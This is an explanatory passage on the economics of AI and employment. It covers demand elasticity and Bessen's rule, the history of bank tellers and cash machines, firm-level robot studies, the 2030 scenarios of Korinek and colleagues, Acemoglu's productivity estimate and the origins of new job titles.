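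Anthropic has gone further than most firms in rebuilding jobs around agents. By August 2026, the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to a company study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, although the company tripled in size and its technical staff kept growing (Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 2026). The pace of work still depended on people. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read what their agents produced. The agents also spent more time waiting for people than working (Hochstein, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026). Anthropic sells the agents and is growing unusually fast, so other firms may not see the same results.

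A broader study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), also finds the effect among junior workers. It measured American companies' exposure by how closely their share prices moved with weekly use of AI agents, then followed their job postings for six months after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent in September 2025. Postings grew 4.73% less for each standard deviation of extra exposure. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not decline. The estimate compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether postings fell across the whole economy.

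A strong bundle of tasks may protect senior workers but not those below them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans shows that a firm can keep its top job intact while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), Jones and the head of a training charity worry that AI will absorb the routine work on which beginners learn. There is little sign of this so far among the technologists who take radiology scans. The San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 technologists short of what a labor market of its size would normally have.

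## How lower prices change employment in the same industry

The running example arrives at 200,000 lost jobs by assuming that customers buy no more than before. But they may buy more once a machine makes the product cheaper, as in Schloss's washer example. Whether the industry ends up with more workers or fewer depends largely on the elasticity of demand.

### The elasticity rule

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derived a simple rule for the effect. Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, that competition forces firms to pass on every saving, and that each unit of the service now needs a fraction x less labor. The price then falls in step, to (1 − x) times its old level. If the elasticity is ε and stays constant, customers buy (1 − x)^(−ε) times as much as before. Employment is the labor in each unit multiplied by the number of units sold:

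new employment / old employment = (1 − x) × (1 − x)^(−ε) = (1 − x)^(1 − ε)

In the running example, x is 0.2 if AI's share of the work takes no human time. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to 0.8^0.5, or 89.4% of its old level, a loss of about 106,000 jobs. With an elasticity of 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saved labor. With an elasticity of 1.5, the occupation gains about 118,000 jobs. The proportional form's estimate of 200,000 lost jobs is correct only if the elasticity is zero.

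A larger saving in labor does not by itself mean a larger loss of jobs, because the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls. The size of the saving affects only how far employment moves. If AI halved the labor in each unit, the occupation would lose about 293,000 jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 but gain about 414,000 at 1.5.

However, the rule assumes that firms pass on all their savings through lower prices. Firms with few competitors can keep some of the savings as profit. The table shows what happens if they pass on only half, so the price falls by 10% instead of 20%.

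| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs, all savings passed on | Change in jobs, half passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200,000 | −200,000 |
| 0.5 | −106,000 | −157,000 |
| 1 | 0 | −111,000 |
| 1.5 | +118,000 | −63,000 |
| 2 | +250,000 | −12,000 |

The figures for half the savings also apply to an industry in which wages are only half of costs, even if competition is fierce. AI also costs money. If a quarter of the saved wages went to the AI supplier, the price would fall by 15%, and the gain at an elasticity of 1.5 would shrink from 118,000 jobs to about 21,000. An elasticity slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to protect employment in most real industries.

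### How the markets for cloth, steel and cars filled up

The rule also treats the elasticity as fixed. Bessen argues that it falls as a product gets cheaper, because people buy the product for its most valuable uses first.

Suppose the values people place on different uses of cloth are spread evenly from zero to $10 a yard. At a price of $8, only a fifth of the possible uses are worth paying for, and a 1% price cut raises sales by 4%. The same cut raises sales by 1% at $5 and by only 0.25% at $2. As machines push the price down from $8, employment rises until the price reaches $5, then falls. Bessen proves that several other common distributions of values produce the same rise and fall.

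In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, according to Bessen's summary of this research for VoxEU. Over that century, an American cotton worker's hourly output rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the total work of making cloth increased despite the machines. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more.

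Bessen measured how much cotton cloth, steel and how many vehicles Americans consumed per person over periods of a century or more, and fitted a demand curve to each series. The estimated elasticities fell from well above 1 to nearly zero:

| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
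| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in all three industries grew for decades and then shrank, although output per hour kept rising fairly steadily. The assumption that prices follow labor costs fit the data well. In Bessen's longer 2017 draft, *Automation and Jobs*, the price of cloth closely tracked the labor needed to make it, as did the price of steel until energy and materials became much more expensive after 1974.

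The same draft separates the effects of technology on jobs from those of trade. American textile mills employed about 350,000 production workers in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71% of that loss, and 80% of the loss in steel, to productivity rising faster than demand. But technology explains only about a third of the textile jobs lost after 1995. Most of the others disappeared because imported clothes drove out the American clothing makers who had bought the mills' cloth.

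The evidence that demand became saturated is stronger than the evidence that falling prices caused this. Bessen found that a curve based only on the calendar year predicted cloth and steel consumption almost as well as one based on productivity. Anything else that changed steadily over the same period, such as incomes, could therefore explain part of the effect that the estimates attribute to price.

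### Which services have room to grow

An exposure score doesn't measure demand elasticity, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately for each service. Bessen reasoned that demand for manufactured goods was by now less elastic than demand for most other things, and tested whether computers had therefore been worse for factory jobs. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing industries and with job growth about 1% a year faster in other industries. When Bessen controlled for lasting differences between industries, the association was negative in both groups, though manufacturing still did worse.

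Legal work is a more direct comparison with AI. Software that searches documents for evidence took over work that paralegals used to do, and Bessen reported in 2018 that the number of paralegals had grown as the software spread. The rule predicts this when demand is elastic, but an association like this can have other causes. For example, an aging population would have raised the demand for radiologists even if AI had made no scan cheaper.

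David George's view that demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit assumes that these elasticities will stay high. Bessen is more cautious and limits the argument to 10 or 20 years. If AI rapidly made financial or health services cheap, demand for them could level off, as demand for cloth did. AI might also replace some occupations completely, and then more demand would not bring the jobs back. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. That record is less reassuring now that AI agents can carry out long sequences of tasks.

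### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the best-known example of a job that survived automation. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and by 2015 the country had more than 400,000. *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans, credit cards and other services.

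Those figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%, since 0.65 × 1.43 is 0.93. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016), though tellers became a smaller share of all workers. Cheaper branches were only part of the reason for the national increase, because deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s also helped banks expand.

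Many retellings leave out the later fall in teller jobs. Vice President J. D. Vance, for example, has told an interviewer that the United States has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), a blog essay that quotes the interview, Oks points out that the number has fallen steeply since 2010. An old edition of *Tellers*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, gives about 608,000 jobs for 2006 and projects 689,000 by 2016. The current edition gives 339,200 jobs for 2025, about a third fewer than in 1980, and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 163,000 in 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025, according to the series *Employed full time* (FRED, 2026).

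Oks blames smartphones. The cash machine took over tasks inside the branch, whereas a banking app gave customers less reason to visit one. The pattern of closures fits this explanation. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) shows that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. Banks have been more likely to close branches where customers move their money in search of better interest rates, and those customers also tend to be comfortable with digital banking. In recent years banks have closed about 5% of branches a year where customers are most sensitive to rates, and less than 2% where they are less sensitive. The pandemic sped up the closures, with more than 4,000 in 2020.

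Cash machines reduced the labor needed in each branch, and banking apps then reduced the number of branches that customers wanted at any price. The elasticity rule covers only the first kind of change, because it assumes that no close substitute is improving at the same time. An economist who correctly estimated the demand for branches in 2004 would still have been wrong about teller employment ten years later. AI could affect paralegals in both ways. It could make their firms' services cheaper, which might bring in more clients, but it could also let people with simple legal problems do without a law firm.

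### Why automating firms can grow while rivals shrink

Companies that automate often hire more people, but that doesn't mean automation creates jobs across the industry. A firm that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals as well as customers new to the industry, so demand for one firm's product is more elastic than demand for the industry's products as a whole.

Suppose an industry has two firms with 500 workers each. One automates, lowers its price and grows to 550 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 420. A study of the automating firm alone would find that employment grew 10%, and comparing the two firms would make automation look even better for jobs. But the industry as a whole has lost 30 jobs.

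*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked at the adopting firms rose by 10.9%, but a rise of 20 percentage points in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment across the industry, according to MIT News. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* reports that Spanish firms that adopted robots increased employment by around 10% within four years, while other firms lost a significant number of jobs.

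Job gains sometimes offset job losses within an industry. *Robots and Work*, a study of American factories from 2010 to 2022, found that plants with robots increased employment by 15% compared with similar plants without them. Plants without robots lost jobs, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out within each industry.

Robots may explain less of the adopting firms' growth than it appears. Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that firms that adopt robots are typically more productive and often already on a different path. A firm with many orders may hire workers and buy robots at the same time. The same caution applies to AI companies that keep hiring while they automate, such as Anthropic. Their growth may take business from firms that sell older software or services, so an estimate for the industry has to include those firms too.

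### When AI competes for the new jobs

The elasticity rule assumes that every unit still needs some human labor, so extra sales create jobs for people. Fofanah's *Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) relaxes that assumption in a computer simulation. It uses a search-and-matching model, in which workers and employers take time to find each other. The simulated market has 25 firms and 300 people looking for work. AI systems apply for whole jobs alongside people, at 70% of the human wage, and firms can dismiss a person to hire an AI.

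Unemployment rose much less when demand for each firm's product was more elastic. The rise was 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, 4.1 at 2, 0.7 at 4 and 0.3 at 8, and the last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. All these elasticities are above 1, where the simple rule predicts that people gain jobs. At an elasticity of 2, the firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but AI ended up holding about a third of the 312.

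When Fofanah kept each firm's number of positions fixed, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, nearly six times as much as when firms could expand. That version is closest to the linear chain, since every job an AI takes is one a person loses. Making AI more expensive did not help human workers either. When AI cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody but expanded less, and unemployment rose by 9.2 points because AI systems still won many of the openings.

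Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real economy. The model also holds wages fixed. In a real labor market, people might keep more of the jobs by accepting lower pay to compete with AI.

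## Where displaced workers and freed spending go

At an elasticity of 0.5, the occupation in the running example loses about 106,000 jobs. Its customers also pay less for the service and have money left over, which a linear chain leaves out.

### What happens to the money customers save

Suppose, as in Bessen's rule, that wages are the only cost and that firms pass on every saving. AI does 20% of the work, so the price falls to 0.8 times its old level and customers buy 0.8^(−0.5), or 1.118, times as much. Their total spending on the service is the price times the quantity:

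0.8 × 1.118 = 0.894

Customers therefore spend 10.6% less while getting 11.8% more of the service. Their spending used to pay 1,000,000 salaries, so the money they save would pay for about 106,000 jobs elsewhere at the same wage. That must equal the number of jobs lost, because when all revenue goes to wages, customers keep every dollar that stops reaching the workers.

The same accounting applies to an industry that grows. At an elasticity of 1.5, the occupation gains about 118,000 jobs because customers spend 11.8% more on it. Unless their incomes have risen, they have to cut other spending by the same amount, which reduces employment in other industries. Reporting the 118,000 as a national gain ignores those losses, just as the linear chain ignores jobs gained elsewhere.

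Any savings that firms keep go to their owners instead. The table shows this amount in salaries, again at an elasticity of 0.5.

| Savings passed on to customers | Jobs lost in the occupation | Salaries' worth of money customers save | Salaries' worth of extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105,600 | 105,600 | 0 |
| Half | 156,700 | 51,300 | 105,400 |
| None | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The pay that workers lose goes to customers through lower prices or to firms as profit. Total spending falls only if the recipients neither spend that money nor invest it in buildings and equipment that people have to make.

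Although the dollar amounts balance, the number of jobs lost and created may differ. If the lost jobs paid $60,000 and the new ones pay $40,000, the same money supports about 158,000 jobs, and a worker who moves to a new job takes a one-third pay cut. Any money spent on rent or electricity directly supports fewer jobs. The new jobs may also be in another city or need other skills.

People tend to spend the money they save on things that machines have not made cheap, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Combine harvesters have cut the farm price of corn to about 10 cents a pound, yet a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. The difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, where many tasks still need people. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. As some kinds of work get cheaper, a growing share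 of spending goes to the kinds that do not. The number of jobs the freed money supports therefore depends on how much human work goes into what people buy next.

### Why local losses do not add up to a national loss

Real evidence supports the knock-on form, but that evidence is about cities. Economists estimate local multipliers, the number of local service jobs that come with each job in a tradable industry. Tradable industries, such as steel and software, sell mostly to customers elsewhere, while barbers and restaurants sell to people nearby. In a replication of a well-known 2010 study of American cities, van Dijk (2015) found that every 100 new tradable jobs came with 84 additional service jobs in the same city. The original estimate was 159, so neither number is precise. Both work out to more than the half a job in the running example.

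This figure comes from comparing cities with one another, so it leaves out any effect that reaches every city equally. It therefore doesn't show that a million tradable jobs lost to AI would eliminate 840,000 service jobs nationwide.

Suppose a firm in Cleveland replaces 1,000 office workers with AI and cuts its prices. Cleveland's restaurants and barbers lose customers and, based on the multiplier, about 840 jobs. The firm's clients, spread across 300 other cities, save roughly as much money as the workers lost. If their extra spending supports 1,000 jobs, that is about three per city, too few for anyone to notice. A study of Cleveland would correctly measure the local losses but miss all the offsetting gains elsewhere.

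People and businesses also move. Moretti, who carried out the 2010 study, includes these moves in his framework for analyzing local labor markets, along with changes in local prices, so a shock in one place spreads to the rest of the economy. Some of Cleveland's office workers would find jobs in other cities and buy their lunches there, and lower rents might attract a new employer to Cleveland. If unemployment rose across the whole country, the central bank could cut interest rates, which it would not do for Cleveland alone.

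A forecaster who applies a multiplier to lost jobs must also apply it to new ones, because the people who take the new jobs also spend their wages on services. If the lost and new jobs support the same number of service jobs, the knock-on effects cancel in the national total. They do not cancel in a city like Cleveland if the new jobs are elsewhere, so a local multiplier is useful for a city's forecast but misleading for a national one.

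### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The freed-spending arithmetic covers one service at a time. To study how automation affects pay across the economy, economists usually use a task-based model, the standard version of which comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, firms assign each of many tasks to workers or to capital, whichever is cheaper. When technology lets capital do more tasks, it affects demand for labor in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand because machines have taken over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand because cheaper production raises output and incomes, and people buy more of everything, including things that workers still make.

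New tasks for people can also offset displacement, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. In their 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, they conclude that automation always lowers labor's share of the income produced and can lower demand for labor even while productivity rises. New tasks always raise both labor's share and the demand for labor.

An identity shows how these effects combine:

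average pay = output per worker × labor share

Suppose output per worker is $100 and the labor share is 60%, so average pay is $60. Machines then take over tasks that accounted for a tenth of workers' pay. That pay now goes to the machines' owners, and the labor share falls to 54%. If output per worker rises by 5%, average pay falls to $56.70. If it rises by 20%, average pay rises to $64.80. Output per worker has to rise by about 11% for average pay to stay at $60.

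In this example, labor's share falls by the same amount whether the machines are slightly or vastly cheaper than the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so" technologies, which displace many workers and save little money. The checkout kiosks in Tawil's example would be so-so automation if they cost the store nearly as much as the cashiers did. Cashiers would lose their jobs, and prices would hardly change. AI Frontiers concludes that workers should hope for AI that beats them "by a mile", because only then do prices fall far enough to leave people with much more to spend.

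### A model of the whole economy

That example assumes the rise in output, whereas a general equilibrium model calculates it from the automation. Korinek and colleagues built such a model to compare views about AI's effects up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI can do some of the tasks in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62.4% of American workers. It does none of the tasks in other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. The model's three scenarios use different values for the same inputs.

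| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity on each of those instances | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of helping | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
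| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it 10% of the times they did those tasks. Korinek and colleagues based the 14% on how people use Claude at work. They set the 10% after a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, reasoning that those firms used it for only some of their work. The 2030 values are assumptions.

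#### How much richer AI makes the economy

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount an economy produces with a given quantity of labor and capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate AI's effect on it with Hulten's theorem, which counts each cost saving in proportion to the share of total spending it applies to. For the substantial scenario, the calculation is

labor share × share of tasks × diffusion × gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

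The formula includes the labor share because the tasks that people did account for 60% of all costs. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a 57% rise in productivity in a form that can be multiplied by the other terms. So AI raises TFP by about 3% (the exact solution is 2.9%). The formula omits the share of AI use that replaces workers because AI raises the economy's productivity equally whether it helps people or replaces them, provided that it cuts costs by the same amount.

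#### Who receives the gain

All income goes either to workers or to owners of capital, so a 3% gain in productivity must raise wages, the return on capital, or both. If investors can always build more data centers and machines at the same cost, competition among them keeps the return on capital where it was, and the whole gain goes to wages. In the substantial scenario, the average wage would end up 5.5% higher than without AI.

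If capital costs no more than before, the average wage depends on productivity and not on displacement, even though automation takes tasks away from workers. Firms automate a task only when doing so is cheaper, and the savings go to workers. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where demand has grown because the economy is richer. Caselli and Manning (2019) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers. They also show that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. However, the average can rise while many people's pay falls.

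This result also applies mostly to the long run. Investors cannot supply unlimited chips and power plants by 2030, so owners of existing capital can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital. In the substantial scenario, the rental price rises by 4.6%. Capital earns 40% of income, so this takes up about 1.8 points of the 2.9% productivity gain. The remaining 1.1 points go to labor, which earns 60% of income, and raise the average wage by about 1.9%.

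The answer depends heavily on how quickly capital can grow. The next table shows the average wage in 2030, relative to an economy without AI, when only that assumption changes. These figures come from the full simulation, which also includes unemployment and AI's effect on research.

| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
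| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Nobody has measured this number for AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3% is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but they defend it by arguing that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it around the world. If they are too optimistic, AI could lower average pay while making the country richer, as the pessimists expect. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), which uses a separate model fitted to the European Union, also finds that the effect on wages depends on the supply of capital. Wages rise and the labor share falls when capital is plentiful, but wages fall when the capital stock is fixed.

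Bastani and colleagues also examine the effect on government budgets. European countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so a falling labor share lowers tax revenue as a share of the economy. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the deficit grows by nearly one percent of national income if governments let public services expand with demand. If governments keep services at their old level, the deficit falls. Reasoning straight from lost jobs to lost taxes leaves out both the larger economy and the choice about services.

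### Why 19% of the work is not 19% of the jobs

In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of all the work that people did, or about 19% of cognitive work. Cognitive employment in the simulation falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, whereas it would fall by 19% if jobs disappeared in proportion to the work AI performs.

If the economy's labor is divided into 100 units, 62.4 of them are cognitive. AI is involved in 12 of those. It helps workers in three and replaces them in the other nine. New tasks give back a quarter of the nine, which leaves a net loss of 6.75 units, all cognitive. Cognitive work falls from 62.4 units to 55.65, or by about 11%.

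The people who did that work do not vanish from the labor force. Once wages and spending have adjusted, the same number of workers does the remaining 93.25 units, and each unit gets slightly more labor than before because a richer economy wants more of it. Cognitive work is now 55.65 of 93.25 units, or 59.7% of the total. Cognitive employment therefore falls from 62.4% of all jobs to 59.7%, a drop of about 4%. (This shortcut ignores the time saved when AI helps a worker, which makes the drop slightly larger.)

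As in the running example, where the saved labor goes depends on demand for each task. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, the economy uses about 0.5% more of it. Half of the labor saved by helpful AI therefore goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half moves elsewhere.

#### The time it takes to change jobs

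Moving elsewhere takes time, and in the model unemployment rises by the number of people whom cognitive employers have let go and other employers have not yet hired. Workers who lose cognitive jobs can look for work in both groups, but in normal times their searches outside their own group are only 17% as effective. Korinek and colleagues chose that figure to match the share of American job-finders who changed groups between 2010 and 2019, which was one in seven. They lower it to 8% and 4% in the other scenarios. A software engineer cannot become an electrician at once, and the move would be harder still if thousands of others were trying to make it. Employers in the growing occupations also take time to advertise the extra jobs.

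Wages affect how many people that is. If cognitive pay fell at once to the level at which everyone could find work, nobody would be laid off. But employers rarely cut pay quickly, so they cut staff instead. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half of the gap each year. They also tested other speeds in the extreme scenario:

- If wages adjust immediately, cognitive pay ends up 42% lower than without AI, and cognitive unemployment is 2.6%.
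- If they close half the gap each year, pay is 11.5% lower and unemployment is 17.9%.
- If they take seven years to close half the gap, pay is 2.8% higher and unemployment is 24%.

The same technology can cause a collapse in pay or a collapse in employment. Forecasters who hold wages fixed, as in a linear chain, count all the harm as unemployment. They can therefore overestimate job losses and underestimate the harm to people who keep their jobs.

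### Three scenarios for 2030

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
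| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario would be a large change by historical standards but still manageable. The labor share would fall nearly as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, while unemployment would be 4.6%. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and entered their answers into the model, the median results were close to this scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and the same unemployment rate.

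The extreme scenario is much closer to what the alarmed forecasters describe. Unemployment of 11.9% would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate was just under 10%. The 9.7% rise in the average wage is also less cheerful than it looks. By the pay identity, total labor income changes by

1.324 × (45.2 / 60) ≈ 1.00

so workers as a group earn what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive practically the whole increase in GDP. Average pay rises only because fewer people share the same total. Within that total, about as much money moves from cognitive workers to everyone else as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They add that governments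 have never made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

Compensating workers would be harder in a so-so version of the future. Korinek and colleagues modeled a case in which AI spreads and saves money as in the substantial scenario, but replaces the worker 90% of the time, creates no new tasks and runs into a shortage of capital. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI, but labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP without AI. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would use up 84% of the economy's gains, leaving little for anyone else. Job losses alone would not show how much this case differs from the extreme one, in which the country has far more to share.

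The model can also test AI Frontiers' claim that workers' share of income rises when AI becomes extraordinarily good. With plentiful capital and no new tasks, the labor share in the extreme scenario falls to about 49%. If AI instead did the automated work at a twentieth of its former cost, the model's formula gives a labor share of about 56%, because people would spend so little on those tasks. Better AI helps workers compared with mediocre AI that does the same tasks, but in this model it brings their share back toward 60% and never above it, unless new tasks appear.

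#### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list several omissions from their model, and the most important ones make the scenarios too mild. The model assumes that prices adjust freely and all output is sold, so it cannot show layoffs reducing spending and causing more layoffs. It also leaves out robotics, which is largely why the scenarios end in 2030. The 33.6% pay rise for electricians, cleaners and nursing assistants in the extreme scenario depends on machines not doing their work. If robots took over some of it, there would be fewer jobs in the occupations that absorb displaced office workers.

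The model also understates the pay people lose when they change occupation. In the model, someone who moves from a cognitive job to another group immediately earns that group's full wage. But Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10% to 20% of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. Because everyone within a group earns the same, the model cannot show whether junior staff lose more than senior staff.

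The model could understate the gains because it leaves out the possibility that better research makes AI itself improve faster. Korinek and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately and describe their innovation effects as likely a lower bound. AI does speed up research in the model, but the extra ideas raise labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work.

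Anthropic sells the technology under study, and it might gain from dramatic forecasts of what AI can do or from calm ones about jobs. Its influence is easiest to see in the starting estimate of AI use, which comes from Claude traffic. The model's structure is standard, though, and Korinek and colleagues publish every equation and a tool in which readers can enter their own assumptions. A more serious worry is that the results depend on the accuracy of the model's assumptions, most of which nobody can check until 2030.

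### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

The best-known skeptical estimate uses the same theorem. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, started from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and calculated that 20% of American labor tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI. From Svanberg and colleagues, he took the finding that firms would save money by automating only 23% of exposed tasks. Two experiments with AI assistants gave an average saving of 27% in labor costs, which comes to 14.4% of total costs because labor is only part of them. Multiplying the three gives

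0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise in TFP of at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%. He judged that about 27% of the exposed tasks are hard for AI to learn, because success depends on context and has no clear measure, and assumed that AI would save only a quarter as much on them. Depending on how much firms invest, he expects GDP to be between 0.9% and 1.6% higher after ten years.

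In Acemoglu's calculation, AI does 4.6% of the economy's tasks. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, it does 4%, 12% or 30%. His estimate is almost the same as their modest scenario, though he allows ten years for it. Skeptics and enthusiasts therefore disagree largely about the inputs.

Two years on, Acemoglu's 27% saving still looks reasonable for people working with AI assistants. A review of experiments summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found productivity gains of 15% to 30% in most real workplaces and 20% to 60% in controlled studies. The 23% is the weakest of his inputs, because it comes from custom-built computer vision, does not carry over to chatbots, and is probably too low for office work. He also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. According to a later revision of *The Tragedy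 of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt AI in production.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies a version of the same formula and gets productivity growth of about 20% over a decade, some thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Dropping the 23%, so that firms automate every exposed task even when that is unprofitable, accounts for about a fourfold difference. Replacing the 27% saving with a projected productivity gain of 175% accounts for a further six- or sevenfold difference. That replacement is a mistake as well as a bold forecast, because producing 175% more per hour does not cut the cost of each unit by 175%. In the logarithms that Korinek and colleagues use, the gain is about 1.01, which would lower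 the estimate to roughly 11%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

A small estimate of productivity growth is not in itself good news for workers. Acemoglu expects few large wage losses, because AI affects a wider mix of people than earlier automation did, but he also expects little wage growth and a wider gap between income from capital and from work. If firms used AI far more widely than he assumes but saved no more on each task, they would be adopting the so-so automation that he and Restrepo warned about.

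## How new kinds of work arise

Most of the calculations so far cover only moves between existing jobs. But people also take up work that was rare or unknown a few decades earlier, such as maintaining wind turbines or defending companies against hackers. A forecaster who uses a linear chain lists today's tasks and crosses off the ones AI can do, but never adds new ones, so the forecast can include only losses.

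In the running example, AI does 20% of the work of 1,000,000 people, or 200,000 people's worth. Suppose that one new task of the same size appears for people for every two that AI takes over. The net loss of work is then

1,000,000 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 100,000

If a new task appears for each one lost, the net loss is zero, though the new tasks may be in other occupations and go to other people. The net loss depends on how fast new tasks appear, which economists have studied by counting new job titles and by tracking how much of each industry's income goes to workers.

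### Counting new job titles

The US census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of tens of thousands of titles. When clerks repeatedly find a job that fits no title, managers decide whether to add it. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index to find the titles added between 1940 and 2018. It excludes rewordings such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already in the index. The new titles include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010).

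"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's occupation index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. A title can be new when the work is not, so the estimate does not mean that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. Restaurants employed wine experts long before 2010, but "sommelier" entered the index only that year, once enough people used the title. The index can also lag behind inventions. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designer had its own entry.

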